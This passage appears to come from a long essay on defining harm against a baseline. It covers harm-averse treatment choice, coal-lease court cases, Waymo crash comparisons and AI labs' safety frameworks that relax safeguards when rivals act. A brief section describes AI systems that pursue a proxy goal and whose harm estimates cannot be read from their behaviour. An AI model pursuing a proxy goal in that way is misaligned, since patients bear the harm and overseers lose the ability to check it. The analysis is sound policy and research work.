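| Compared with | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by treatment 1 | Harmed by treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Treatment 1 | 30 | 0 | 16 |
| Treatment 2 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Whatever would have saved that patient | 46 | 16 | 16 |

Treatment 2 harms 16 of every 100 people compared with treatment 1, because 80% would have survived treatment 1 and 20% of those are allergic to treatment 2. Multiplying the two percentages is valid only if the allergy is unrelated to the traits that decide whether treatment 1 works. The number harmed would be 0 if the same patients died under either treatment, and 20 if no patient would die under both.

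The last row compares each patient's result with the best result that any option would have given her. Richens and colleagues, who attribute this comparison to the quantitative version of Beckers and colleagues' definition, object that when a drug fails someone whom another drug would have saved, doctors usually call the first drug less effective, not harmful. The stricter comparison might be reasonable for a doctor who could tell in advance which drug would work.

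### Giving harm extra weight

Someone who cares only about expected well-being has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues therefore subtract an additional penalty for harm:

score = expected well-being − λ × expected harm

The weight on the harm penalty, λ, is called harm aversion. At λ = 0 there is no penalty. At λ = 1, a doctor accepts an extra unit of expected harm only if it brings at least 2 extra units of expected benefit.

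If the default is no treatment, treatment 1 scores 80 and treatment 2 scores 80 − 10λ, so any harm aversion favours treatment 1. If the default is treatment 2, it scores 80 and treatment 1 scores 80 − 16λ, so the same rule favours treatment 2. A drug cannot do harm compared with itself, so a hospital that compares new drugs with its current one gives the current one an advantage.

Harm aversion can also lead to more deaths. Suppose only 16% of patients are allergic to treatment 2, so that out of every hundred patients given it, 84 survive and 8 die who would have lived without treatment. A doctor with λ above 0.5 still chooses treatment 1, and 4 more patients in every hundred die than under treatment 2. A drafter who chooses λ is in effect deciding how many extra deaths from the disease to accept for each patient saved from being killed by the treatment.

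Reducing expected harm can require giving up much less benefit when doses vary continuously. Richens and colleagues applied their method to a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, based on data from several trials. With λ at 100, the best dose fell from 19.3 to 17.3 milligrams a day. A dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90% while reducing the drug's effect by only 2%.

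Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10 to her return, or cancel the investment and give her back $80. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the $10 trade. If the penalty is large enough, it cancels the investment, because it treats market swings as though it had caused them. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the $10 trade once λ, the weight on harm, is above about 12. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a small penalty on harm does not stop the assistant from acting recklessly.

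### What trial data leave open

A trial cannot show how many people a treatment harmed in this sense. It gives the survival rate in each group, but the harm depends on how many patients would have died with the treatment and lived without it, and nobody observes both outcomes for the same patient.

The survival rates do set limits:

largest possible harm = the smaller of (share who survive untreated) and (share who die when treated)

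smallest possible harm = share who survive untreated − share who survive when treated, or 0 if that is negative

For both treatments, the limits are 0% and 20%. The trials give identical results, so they cannot show which drug harms nobody and which harms 10%. We can tell them apart because we know that treatment 1 leaves the patients it doesn't help as they were.

A common shortcut is to assume that patients who died after treatment would have had the same chance of surviving without it as untreated patients. For treatment 2 this gives 20% × 50% = 10%, which matches the model. For treatment 1 it also gives 10%, but the true figure is 0, because everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it.

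Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit in place of the unknown harm, which guarantees that nobody accepts more harm than the rule allows. But this can be overcautious. Using the upper limit, both treatments score 80 − 20λ, while withholding treatment scores 50. If λ is above 1.5, a doctor would withhold even treatment 1, which harms nobody, and 30 more patients in every hundred would die.

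Better measurements can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test could identify the robust patients. In that group, everyone survives untreated and 20% die after treatment 2, so the treatment harmed exactly those 20%. In the other group, nobody survives untreated, so the treatment harmed no one. The total harmed is 10% of all patients, and this calculation doesn't assume that the traits are independent. It would help a hospital to find out which patients survive untreated before debating the size of λ.

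The same difficulty affects machines trained on outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, any scoring system based only on acts and their outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful act after some possible change in the environment, even if the machine then retrains. An act is needlessly harmful if another act would do at least as well on average and cause less harm. To prove this, they construct environments where the outcome statistics are identical but the harms differ, so no score based on those statistics can be right in all of them.

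### Three treatments in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, object that comparisons of harm can contradict one another when there are more than two options. They invent three ways of handling latent tuberculosis, an infection that is not yet causing active disease, and rank the outcomes from 1 (worst) to 6 (best):

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome | Average rank |
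|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die within a year (1) | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2) | 1/2 recover, with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop multidrug-resistant tuberculosis (3) | 1/6 recover, without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

They compare the options in pairs and switch to a new one if it makes at least as many people better off as worse off. Trials give only a range for each share:

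| Switch | Better off | Worse off |
|---|---|---|
| From no treatment to strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From strong to weak antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| From weak antibiotics to no treatment | 2/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 1/3 |

In the first switch, strong antibiotics harm only patients who develop the extensively resistant disease and would otherwise have kept the latent one. Half of patients develop the resistant disease. The share harmed is 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3 if that half includes all of the 1/6 who would have died untreated, and 1/2 if it includes none of them.

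A doctor following this rule would move from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment, even though every step makes at least as many people better off as worse off. Sawant and Stensrud show that this cycle occurs under a wide range of assumptions about how patients' outcomes are related. The only exceptions are extreme cases, where the patients who do worst under one option do best under the next.

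Counting each harmed patient more heavily than each benefited one doesn't restore a consistent ranking. If harm counts more than twice as much, the doctor never switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, or from strong antibiotics to weak ones. If it counts more than five times as much, she stays with whichever option she started with.

Measuring every option against one fixed baseline does remove the circle, because each option then has a single harm figure and numbers cannot run in a circle. But the ranking depends on the baseline:

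| Baseline | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by strong antibiotics | Harmed by weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 | 2/3 to 5/6 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| Weak antibiotics | 1/6 to 1/3 | 1/2 to 2/3 | 0 |

In each row the baseline does the least harm, and the order of the other two depends on which baseline the drafter picked. The baseline must also stay fixed. If a hospital compares each new treatment with whichever one it currently uses, it will keep switching in a circle, as the doctor did.

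The circle arises because the rule counts how many people are worse off but ignores by how much, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding some nausea. The formula of Richens and colleagues measures the size of each loss, and their theorem rules out this kind of circle. If benefits and harms have equal weight, a switch is worthwhile only when it raises expected well-being, which cannot rise at every step of a circle. Giving harm extra weight makes a switch even harder to justify. The objection therefore defeats rules that count the people harmed, but not rules that measure the amount of harm.

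### Comparing averages instead

Sawant and Stensrud would replace this notion of harm with one based on expected utility. They call a treatment harmful if patients do worse on average than they would with the standard of care. This definition always gives a consistent ranking, and a good trial supplies all the data needed to apply it.

It still requires a number for how good each outcome is, and the choice of numbers can reverse the ranking. Sawant and Stensrud give two scales from 0 to 10, both of which put the outcomes in the same order:

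| Values of the six outcomes, worst to best | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Measuring the size of each person's loss requires such a scale too, so this is no reason to prefer either approach.

A more serious problem with averages is that one patient's gain cancels another's loss. Treatments 1 and 2 both raise survival from 50% to 80%, so neither is harmful on this definition, even though treatment 2 kills 10 of every 100 patients who take it, and those 10 would have recovered without it. A health service choosing which drug to buy may accept that, but an average is a poor substitute for a rule that protects individuals. A drafter who has only trial data could require an average improvement and also cap the largest possible harm.

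### When nothing settles what would have happened

The calculations so far assume that each patient has a definite fate under each treatment, even if nobody knows what it is. Peet and Pitcovski ask what happens if the world is chancy. On some interpretations of quantum mechanics, a ball has a minute chance of staying in the air when you let go of it. On the standard account of counterfactuals, "if you had let go, it would have fallen" is true only if the ball falls in all the nearest worlds where you let go. In some of those worlds it stays in the air, so the statement is not true.

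Suppose a woman dies at 20. In most of the nearest worlds where she survives, the rest of her life is worth 2, 4 or 6 to her. In one, a quantum accident damages her brain and leaves her in constant pain, so the rest of her life is worth −10. Her death could count as anything from a harm of 6 to a benefit of 10. Peet and Pitcovski think nearly every event has a freak alternative like this, so almost nothing would be definitely harmful.

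Expected harm reduces this problem by weighting each alternative by its probability, so the life of pain barely affects the result if its chance is one in a billion. Peet and Pitcovski consider similar repairs, which judge harm by what happens in most of the nearest worlds or ignore freak worlds. They argue that these repairs lead to another problem when the freak event actually happens.

In one example, a person's life is on course for a total value of −100. A process begins that would raise the total to 150, but an event stops the process. A quantum accident that could not have happened without the event then raises the total to 200. The event has benefited the person by 50, because the life would have been worth 150 without it. But if the event had not occurred, the likely alternative would have been the event without the accident, which would have left the life at −100. The event's absence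 would therefore have been a benefit of 250, five times the benefit of the event itself.

This asymmetry comes from comparing a lucky result with a forecast. If both comparisons use forecasts made before the event, the event has an expected harm of 250 and its absence has an expected benefit of 250, so the asymmetry disappears. A rule should therefore specify whether to judge acts by what people could expect at the time or by what happened, and it should use the same standard in both directions.

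Peet and Pitcovski also describe Alfi, who catches a plane that crashes. On the repaired accounts, missing the flight would have harmed him if a quantum event caused the crash, but benefited him if a drunk pilot made it inevitable. They think the cause should make no difference. But the cause reasonably matters to a rule based on forecasts, because the drunk pilot made the flight dangerous before take-off. They tentatively favour abandoning the counterfactual comparative account, though they admit no rival explains how death harms the person who dies.

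### Learning treatments that do less harm

Recent work has applied harm penalties to sequences of decisions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a program to choose treatments using this score:

score = outcome − β × harm rate

The harm rate is the share of people for whom the chosen treatment turns out worse than a reference treatment, and β is the weight of the penalty. In one example, four patients can have surgery or medication at each of two stages. Surgery at both stages gives the best total outcome, 30, but has a harm rate of one half. Surgery at the first stage and medication at the second gives 29, with a harm rate of one quarter.

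To estimate the harm rate, the program needs a value for how closely each patient's outcomes under the two treatments are related. Li and colleagues represent this by a correlation, ρ, which can't be estimated from any amount of data. Suppose a treatment beats the reference by 1 point on average, and outcomes under each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With their formula, the same trial results give a harm rate of 24% if ρ is 0, 16% if ρ is 0.5 and about 1% if ρ is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values of ρ.

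They tested the method on data for 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. With ρ at 0, the results were:

| Treatment policy | Outcome score | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| As in the data | 3.35 | 38.3% |
| Learned, no harm penalty | 6.06 | 26.8% |
| Learned, β = 3 | 5.32 | 12.2% |
| Learned, β = 7 | 5.10 | 6.5% |

The learned policies with a penalty beat the treatment in the data on both measures. Li and colleagues found similar results with ρ at 0.5 and 1. But they report the same 26.8% harm rate for the policy without a penalty at all three values of ρ, even though the harm rate in their formula depends on ρ. The test is therefore weak evidence that the choice of ρ doesn't matter.

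Li and colleagues compare every treatment with the same reference treatment, so their harm rates cannot produce a circular ranking in which A is more harmful than B, B more than C, and C more than A. But the harm rate counts a slight loss the same as a severe one. They also define a version that measures the size of the loss, which suits a no-harm rule better.

### An AI's own estimate of the harm it does

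A rule may treat an agent more severely if the agent expected to do harm. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) study how much an observer can infer about an AI system's expectation of harm from its behaviour. They assume that the system's decisions follow from an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the setting where the system was trained. They define a belief as a probability calculated from that model, and make no claim about how the system works inside.

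They prove that the observed decisions and outcomes limit the system's estimate of its own harm to a range, but generally do not determine it exactly. Two internal models can predict the same survival rates but differ on which patients would have lived under another treatment. Suppose a medical AI has correctly learned that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with treatment 2. It may estimate that treatment 2 harms nobody, or that it harms 20% of patients. If it only maximises survival, it will prescribe the same treatment either way.

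The range widens if the internal model is only approximately correct, or if the system has learned to pursue something that merely resembles the patient's health. Bellot and colleagues show that the problem is worse for fairness, because behaviour alone can never establish that a system regards its decisions as unfair. Unfair here means that the system expects a person's outcome would have been different if that person had belonged to another group. An investigator who needs to know whether an AI expected to harm a patient must therefore look beyond its record of prescriptions and results.

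## How "someone else would do it" fares in practice

The replacement baseline depends on a forecast of what someone else would have done. In the example of the contractor who buried waste near a family's well, the forecast was given. Officials who approve coal mines, companies that run driverless cars and developers of AI models have to make the forecast themselves, and they often stand to gain from a particular answer.

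### Coal from another mine

An official who approves a coal mine can argue that the mine will make no difference to the climate, because power stations will burn the same amount of coal either way and would buy it from other mines if this one were not approved. Lawyers call this the market substitution argument. The replacement actor here is every other mine that could supply the same customers.

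The US Bureau of Land Management relied on this argument when it approved four coal leases in Wyoming's Powder River Basin. The leases covered about 2 billion tons of coal and would let two mines keep producing 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of American output. Burning that coal would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly 6% of US emissions in 2008. The bureau had to compare approval with a "no action" alternative, in which it issued no leases, and concluded that national emissions would be about the same either way.

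Environmental groups sued, and the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the comparison in *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017). The bureau had produced no evidence that other mines could easily make up 230 million tons a year, or could do so at a similar price. The judges added that even with better data they would have found the assumption irrational, because it contradicted basic supply and demand. Losing that much coal would tend to raise the price, and power companies burn less coal when it costs more. A government energy forecast that the bureau itself had used showed this effect. In the forecast's high-cost scenario, coal in 2030 cost 52% more than in the main forecast, and Americans used 16% less of it.

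The bureau also weakened its case by saying that it expected the substitute coal to be more expensive and to do more environmental damage. Wyoming argued in court that the substitute would come from the same basin and be just as cheap, but the bureau had never said so. Coal from a neighbouring mine at the same price might replace nearly all the lost supply, while more expensive coal from far away would replace less.

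Between full replacement and none lies a range that the bureau never estimated. Suppose that when the price of coal rises by 1%, other mines produce 0.7% more and customers use 0.3% less. The second figure is close to the ratio in the government forecast, and the first is made up. If some coal stays in the ground, the price rises until extra production and lower use together close the gap, so roughly:

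share not replaced = fall in use ÷ (fall in use + rise in other production) = 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7) = 30%

For every 10 tons left in the ground, other mines then supply 7, and nobody burns the other 3. For the Wyoming leases, different shares give these results:

| Share that other mines replace | Extra carbon dioxide from approving the leases, million tons a year |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 90% | 38 |
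| 70% | 115 |
| 0% | 382 |

The table assumes that the substitute coal is equally dirty and that no other fuel replaces the coal nobody burns. If customers switch to a fuel with half the emissions, the 115 falls to about 57, which is still far from zero. The formula also gives about the same share for a small mine as for a large one, so an official cannot assume full replacement just because one small mine would barely affect the market.

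The judges told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place, and mining had already begun under three of them. The law governs what an agency must find out and disclose, and an agency that has done so may choose the more damaging option if its reasons are rational. The judges also declined to require a computer model of the energy market. They rejected the figure of 100% because it was unsupported, and the bureau could still have argued for 90% with evidence. A similar challenge would probably be harder to win today, because a 2025 US Supreme Court ruling on a railway in Utah told judges to give agencies more leeway over what an environmental review has to cover.

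The Land and Environment Court of New South Wales, Australia, considered the same argument in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), where it had to decide for itself whether an open-cut coal mine at Rocky Hill should go ahead. Chief Judge Brian Preston refused consent. The mine was planned to produce 21 million tonnes over 16 years, according to InforMEA, a database of environmental law. That is about 1.3 million tonnes a year, less than a hundredth of what the Wyoming leases would supply.

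The company argued that other mines would replace the coal, that a refusal would move emissions elsewhere, and that other projects might offset them. The court rejected these arguments, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning*. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019) says the market substitution defence failed because of Preston's review of the latest expert evidence on coal demand and climate change.

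Walker (2019), in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning [2019] NSWLEC 7*, stresses that this was a decision on the merits, whereas in many leading climate cases judges only review whether an official decided lawfully. This difference affects who loses when the forecast of a replacement is weak. The environmental groups had to show that the Wyoming bureau had reasoned badly, and they won because the bureau had almost no evidence. The Australian company had to persuade a judge who was weighing the mine's costs and benefits afresh, so a merely possible replacement did not help it. A drafter who allows the replacement argument should put the burden of proof on whoever relies on it. Otherwise every mining company can argue that another mine would replace its own, as each of the willing contractors could.

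Preston refused the Rocky Hill mine mainly on social and economic grounds, as Clayton Utz's *New decision rejects long-standing arguments concerning greenhouse gas emissions* (2019) notes, so the company might have lost even with a convincing forecast of market substitution. But his climate reasoning soon had influence elsewhere. Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources Case* reports that the state's Independent Planning Commission rejected another large coal mine, Bylong, on similar grounds in September 2019.

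### The driver a driverless car replaces

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has better evidence about its replacement than the coal bureau had, because more than a century of human driving has left crash records. Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026) that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

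If comparable human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance, Waymo's cars had 18. The reduction changes if someone other than a comparable human driver would have made the trip. In this table, the 100 and 18 follow from Waymo's result, and the other crash figures are made up:

| Who would have driven | Injury crashes without Waymo | With Waymo | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparable human driver | 100 | 18 | 82% fewer |
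| A careful driver with half as many crashes | 50 | 18 | 64% fewer |
| A drunk driver with four times as many | 400 | 18 | 96% fewer |
| A rival's safer driverless car | 12 | 18 | 50% more |
| Nobody, because the passenger would have stayed at home | 0 | 18 | 18 more |

Without Waymo, some passengers would have driven themselves, some would have taken a taxi, and others would have walked or not gone out. Suppose a fifth of the miles are trips that nobody would otherwise have driven. The baseline then falls from 100 to 80, and the reduction falls from 82% to about 78%. If the other trips replace comparable drivers, new trips would have to make up 82% of all miles before the benefit disappeared. Waymo's figure therefore does not depend much on how many extra trips its cars create.

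Empty driving has a larger effect. If a driverless taxi travels half a mile without a passenger for every mile with one, it drives 1.5 miles to replace one mile in a private car. Its 18 crashes become 27, and the reduction falls to 73%. This adjustment would be too large if the passenger would otherwise have called an ordinary taxi, which also drives empty between fares. Crashes per mile are enough to compare two drivers, but a city that wants to know how the taxis have changed the number of crashes on its streets needs to count crashes per trip.

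Even choosing a "comparable" driver involves several decisions. Crash risk varies with road speed, traffic and time of day, so the human miles have to come from similar places and times. The human crash count also has to include minor collisions, which people don't always report to the police. If the benchmark omits those while the company records all of its own, human drivers look safer than they are. Leaving out drunk drivers would lower the human crash rate too. That makes sense for someone choosing between Waymo and a sober friend, but a city that left them out would miss some of the crashes driverless cars could prevent.

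A low crash rate doesn't settle a claim about a particular crash. Suppose human drivers would have injured 100 people, while driverless cars injure 18 others instead. The formula gives a harm of 18 when applied person by person. If we instead compare each person's risk before any car sets out, nobody whose risk has fallen counts as harmed. A regulator deciding whether to license the cars can reasonably use this second comparison, but a cyclist hit by one of them should not lose her claim because other people avoided injury.

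The replacement driver will also change over time. If more new cars brake automatically, human drivers will have fewer crashes, and a comparison with the human drivers of 2026 will make a driverless car of 2036 look better than it should. Once driverless taxis compete mainly with one another, the most likely replacement for a Waymo will be another company's driverless car.

### When a rival has already released a dangerous model

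AI developers face the opposite problem, because their rivals' behaviour can make the comparison world more dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could contribute to severe harm, which the company defines as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It has two danger thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if, for example, it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known biological weapons. OpenAI commits not to deploy such a model until its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk.

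But OpenAI may relax those safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable ones. OpenAI reasons that such a release could make severe harm much more likely whatever OpenAI does, which would limit how much its own safeguards can reduce the risk. If a rival's model gives anyone instructions for making a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to provide them may protect few people.

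To relax its safeguards after a rival's release, OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that the release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* presented the clause as a response to shifts in the field. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

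The coal bureau only predicted that other mines would step in, whereas OpenAI has to confirm that a rival has already acted. But even after a rival has released a dangerous model, a second one could add to the danger. Suppose the rival's model creates a 10% chance of a catastrophe within a year. If the same attackers would use either model, and both models give the same help, relaxing OpenAI's safeguards might leave the chance at 10%. If OpenAI's model helps other attackers, or succeeds at steps where the rival's fails, the chance might rise to 15%. OpenAI would then have added 5 percentage points to the risk, even though the rival created most of it.

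The requirement to stay more protective than the rival prevents two companies from using each other as an excuse, provided both adopt it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 on some scale and a rival's score 60. OpenAI may go down to 61 if it judges that the overall risk stays about the same. The rival cannot then cite OpenAI's relaxation to justify its own, because OpenAI is still stricter. But the limit for both depends on the least careful developer. If a third company releases a model with safeguards that score 30, both could go down to 31 on the same judgement.

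OpenAI also considers rivals' models in its ordinary decisions. Its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient and must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds. OpenAI does not specify whether a higher baseline should make the group stricter or more lenient. It attaches the conditions about public acknowledgement and staying ahead of the rival only to the clause on relaxing safeguards. A drafter who wants those conditions to work should apply them wherever a rival's conduct can affect the decision.

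The framework may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting it because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. OpenAI was still applying the framework on September 1, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

### Measuring added risk from a fixed year

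OpenAI also uses a baseline to decide which dangers the framework covers. One criterion is that a harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost with existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI. The High threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares a beginner using the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union, keeps this comparison.

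The date keeps every later model out of the baseline. To see why that matters, suppose a rule lets a company release any model that raises the share of beginners who could make a weapon by no more than 3 percentage points. Two companies take turns to release models:

| Best tools available | Beginners who could succeed | Added since 2021 | Added by this release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 1% | – | – |
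| Company A's first model | 4% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Company B's first model | 7% | 6 points | 3 points |
| Company A's second model | 10% | 9 points | 3 points |
| Company B's second model | 13% | 12 points | 3 points |

If each company compares its model with whatever is already available, all four releases pass, although together they make success 13 times as likely. If both companies must compare with 2021, only the first release passes. The comparison with current tools works like the stepwise-inaction baseline in the vase experiments, where each change became part of the baseline as soon as the agent made it. With several companies, each can also use the others' releases to make its own look small.

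OpenAI's rival-release clause is open to the same problem. Its test is whether relaxing safeguards would meaningfully increase the overall risk, but it gives no date from which to measure the increase. Several small relaxations could each pass that test even if their combined effect would not. Chen's insurance scheme deals with a similar temptation by charging for accumulated exposure. A safety policy could likewise limit the total increase in risk since a given year.

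The fixed year has a drawback, because nobody in 2026 is limited to the tools of 2021. If anyone can download a model that already gives the same help, a company that refuses to provide it may stop few attackers while making work harder for legitimate biologists. A company deciding whether a particular safeguard is worth having needs to know what attackers can do today. The fixed year is more useful for deciding whether a capability is dangerous, because a competitor's release of something similar should not by itself change that answer.

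A baseline can also move without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI's lowest risk tier for biological and chemical weapons covers models that give minimal advantage over publicly available information or search engines, and the company names no year for the comparison. Search engines now include AI-written answers, so a model could stay in this tier while both it and the search engines became more dangerous. OpenAI does set a date for models that speed up AI research. It compares the help they give with its researchers' productivity in 2024, before later AI assistants had raised it.

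Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a similar date. One of its thresholds covers models that would let a well-funded team develop a novel chemical or biological weapon when it would otherwise have to recruit one of a small number of leading specialists, perhaps hundreds worldwide. A footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise". The two companies' thresholds concern different weapons and different users, so the difference in years does not show that either is stricter. But if they measured the same danger, and the models of 2023 already gave some help, a new model would appear to add less risk against a 2023 baseline than against a 2021 one.

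### Commitments that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic has also made some of its commitments conditional on its competitors' behaviour. Its earlier policy committed it to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, dropped that approach. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, 2026, gives the reason.

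Anthropic argues that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. It says that if it paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would lead the field and the careful ones could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, was blunter, telling Time that he didn't think unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

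This is the contractor's argument about the more careless bidder. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. It has thus changed its commitments based on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a confirmed release.

The forecast could still be right, because competition among AI developers is intense and a rival would have little reason to wait for a company that stopped. But the Wyoming judges' objection to perfect substitution also applies here. Developers learn from one another's models and compete for the same customers, so if one paused, the others might move somewhat more slowly. If rivals replaced 80% of the progress that Anthropic gave up, the pause would still remove the other 20%. Whether that would outweigh the loss of a careful developer depends on how much more dangerous the rivals' 80% would be, and neither Anthropic nor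 its critics can infer that from the existence of competitors.

Anthropic separates what it plans to do whatever its competitors do from more ambitious measures that it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help beginners make known chemical or biological weapons, it says that it will maintain or improve its existing protections, and it expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. The gap between its plans and its recommendations is wider for models that could automate AI research. For these, it plans to carry out ambitious security projects, keep logs of all critical development work and publish reports on the risks. It recommends a much more demanding standard for the industry, under which a developer should make a strong argument that even a team backed by a leading state could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require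 security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

Anthropic says that it cannot promise to follow such recommendations alone, but it has made further commitments that apply when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too. OpenAI, by contrast, starts with the stricter requirement and may relax it after confirming that a rival is careless. If a competitor keeps its safeguards secret, neither company can confirm anything, so OpenAI stays bound by the stricter requirement and Anthropic by its own less demanding plan.

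Many of the objections to Anthropic's change concern the promise itself. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it has broken its commitments, and that some now doubt whether any AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite replies that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, and that earlier versions specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The writer also concedes that readers could easily have thought Anthropic had bound itself to pause alone, and that the company is responsible for this.

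A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objects that being able to revise a policy is very different from writing a condition into it. If Anthropic had always meant to keep its commitments only while others made equivalent ones, it could have said so in the policy. The objection holds even if Anthropic is right about its rivals. People who rely on a conditional promise can watch whether the condition still holds and make other arrangements if it doesn't, but they can't do that if the company adds the condition when the promise becomes hard to keep.

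## Who sets the baseline

OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the comparisons in their own safety policies, and the Wyoming coal bureau picked the assumption that made its own leases look harmless. A no-harm rule could instead give the choice to the people affected, to a rule-writer in advance or to a judge afterwards. It could also leave the comparison open, so that it depends on what people have in mind when they ask whether somebody did harm.

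### Agreed facts, disputed baselines

People can agree on every fact of a case and still disagree about the baseline. Beckers and colleagues imagine that Batman considers tipping his waiter and decides to keep the money. Saying that he harmed the waiter sounds natural in the US, where waiters depend on tips and almost always get them, but not in European countries where nobody expects a tip. Under their definition, an act is harmful only if it leaves the victim below a default level of well-being. If the waiter's well-being is 50 without the tip and 55 with it, an American might set the default at 55 and a European at 50. Without the tip, the waiter is below only the American default.

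Beckers and colleagues treat Batman's golf clubs the same way. Robin normally has no reason to expect a set, so Batman does no harm by keeping them. But suppose Batman is a professional golfer, Robin has been his reliable caddy for years, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season. If Batman buys none this year, they find it plausible that he has harmed Robin.

Custom sets the default in both cases, which helps a drafter when the custom is clear. But then Robin can complain only because Batman was generous before, so a cautious employer would never give the first set. Some customs are also bad. If a factory has always dumped waste in a river, custom would make dirty water the default for everyone downstream.

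The dispute over the self-driving car that hit a safety fence is about which options to count. The maker gave the car only two options, hitting the fence or doing nothing. Bob, the injured driver, counts a third, alerting him. He says he would have swerved into the oncoming lane, passed the stationary car and swerved back. Beckers and colleagues want to show exactly where the two sides disagree, and do not decide who is right.

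A rule has to count more than the options in the car's software, because the maker chose those options. Otherwise, a maker can improve its legal position by programming fewer of them. Bob's list has the opposite fault, since it includes a manoeuvre when we have only his word that he could perform it. A drafter could count any option that an ordinary driver can carry out on a test track in the time available.

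The available options affect whether an act counts as harm, even when nobody has designed them. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls Betty out of a fast river and breaks her arm. If the only alternative was to let Betty drown, Veronica did no harm. If Veronica could have saved her without breaking the arm, whether she harmed Betty depends on whether the default is that Betty is unhurt or that she drowns. Beckers and colleagues think drowning is a defensible default, because getting out alive was presumably all that mattered to Betty.

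They also describe a hospital where an AI system reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors. The system overlooks an operable tumour and the patient dies. The family and the hospital agree that a doctor would probably have found the tumour. The family therefore compares the death with what would have happened if a doctor had read the scan. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy, so the comparison should include only what could have happened under that policy.

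Suppose doctors would miss 50 tumours among 1,000 such patients, and the system misses 30, including 10 that doctors would have found. The system saves 20 more patients than doctors would, but 10 people die who would have lived. The hospital's comparison is the right one for deciding whether to keep the system, though it gives the families of those 10 no grounds for complaint.

Richens and colleagues let the person asking about harm choose the default action. In two of their examples, a patient dies after someone gives no treatment. In the first, that person is a doctor whose clinical guidelines require her to give treatment 1, and in the second it is a passing bystander with no duty of care. They compare the doctor with someone who gives treatment 1, and the bystander with someone who gives no treatment. In their model, 60% of the patients who die untreated would have lived with treatment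 1, so the doctor's harm is 0.6 of a life and the bystander's is 0.

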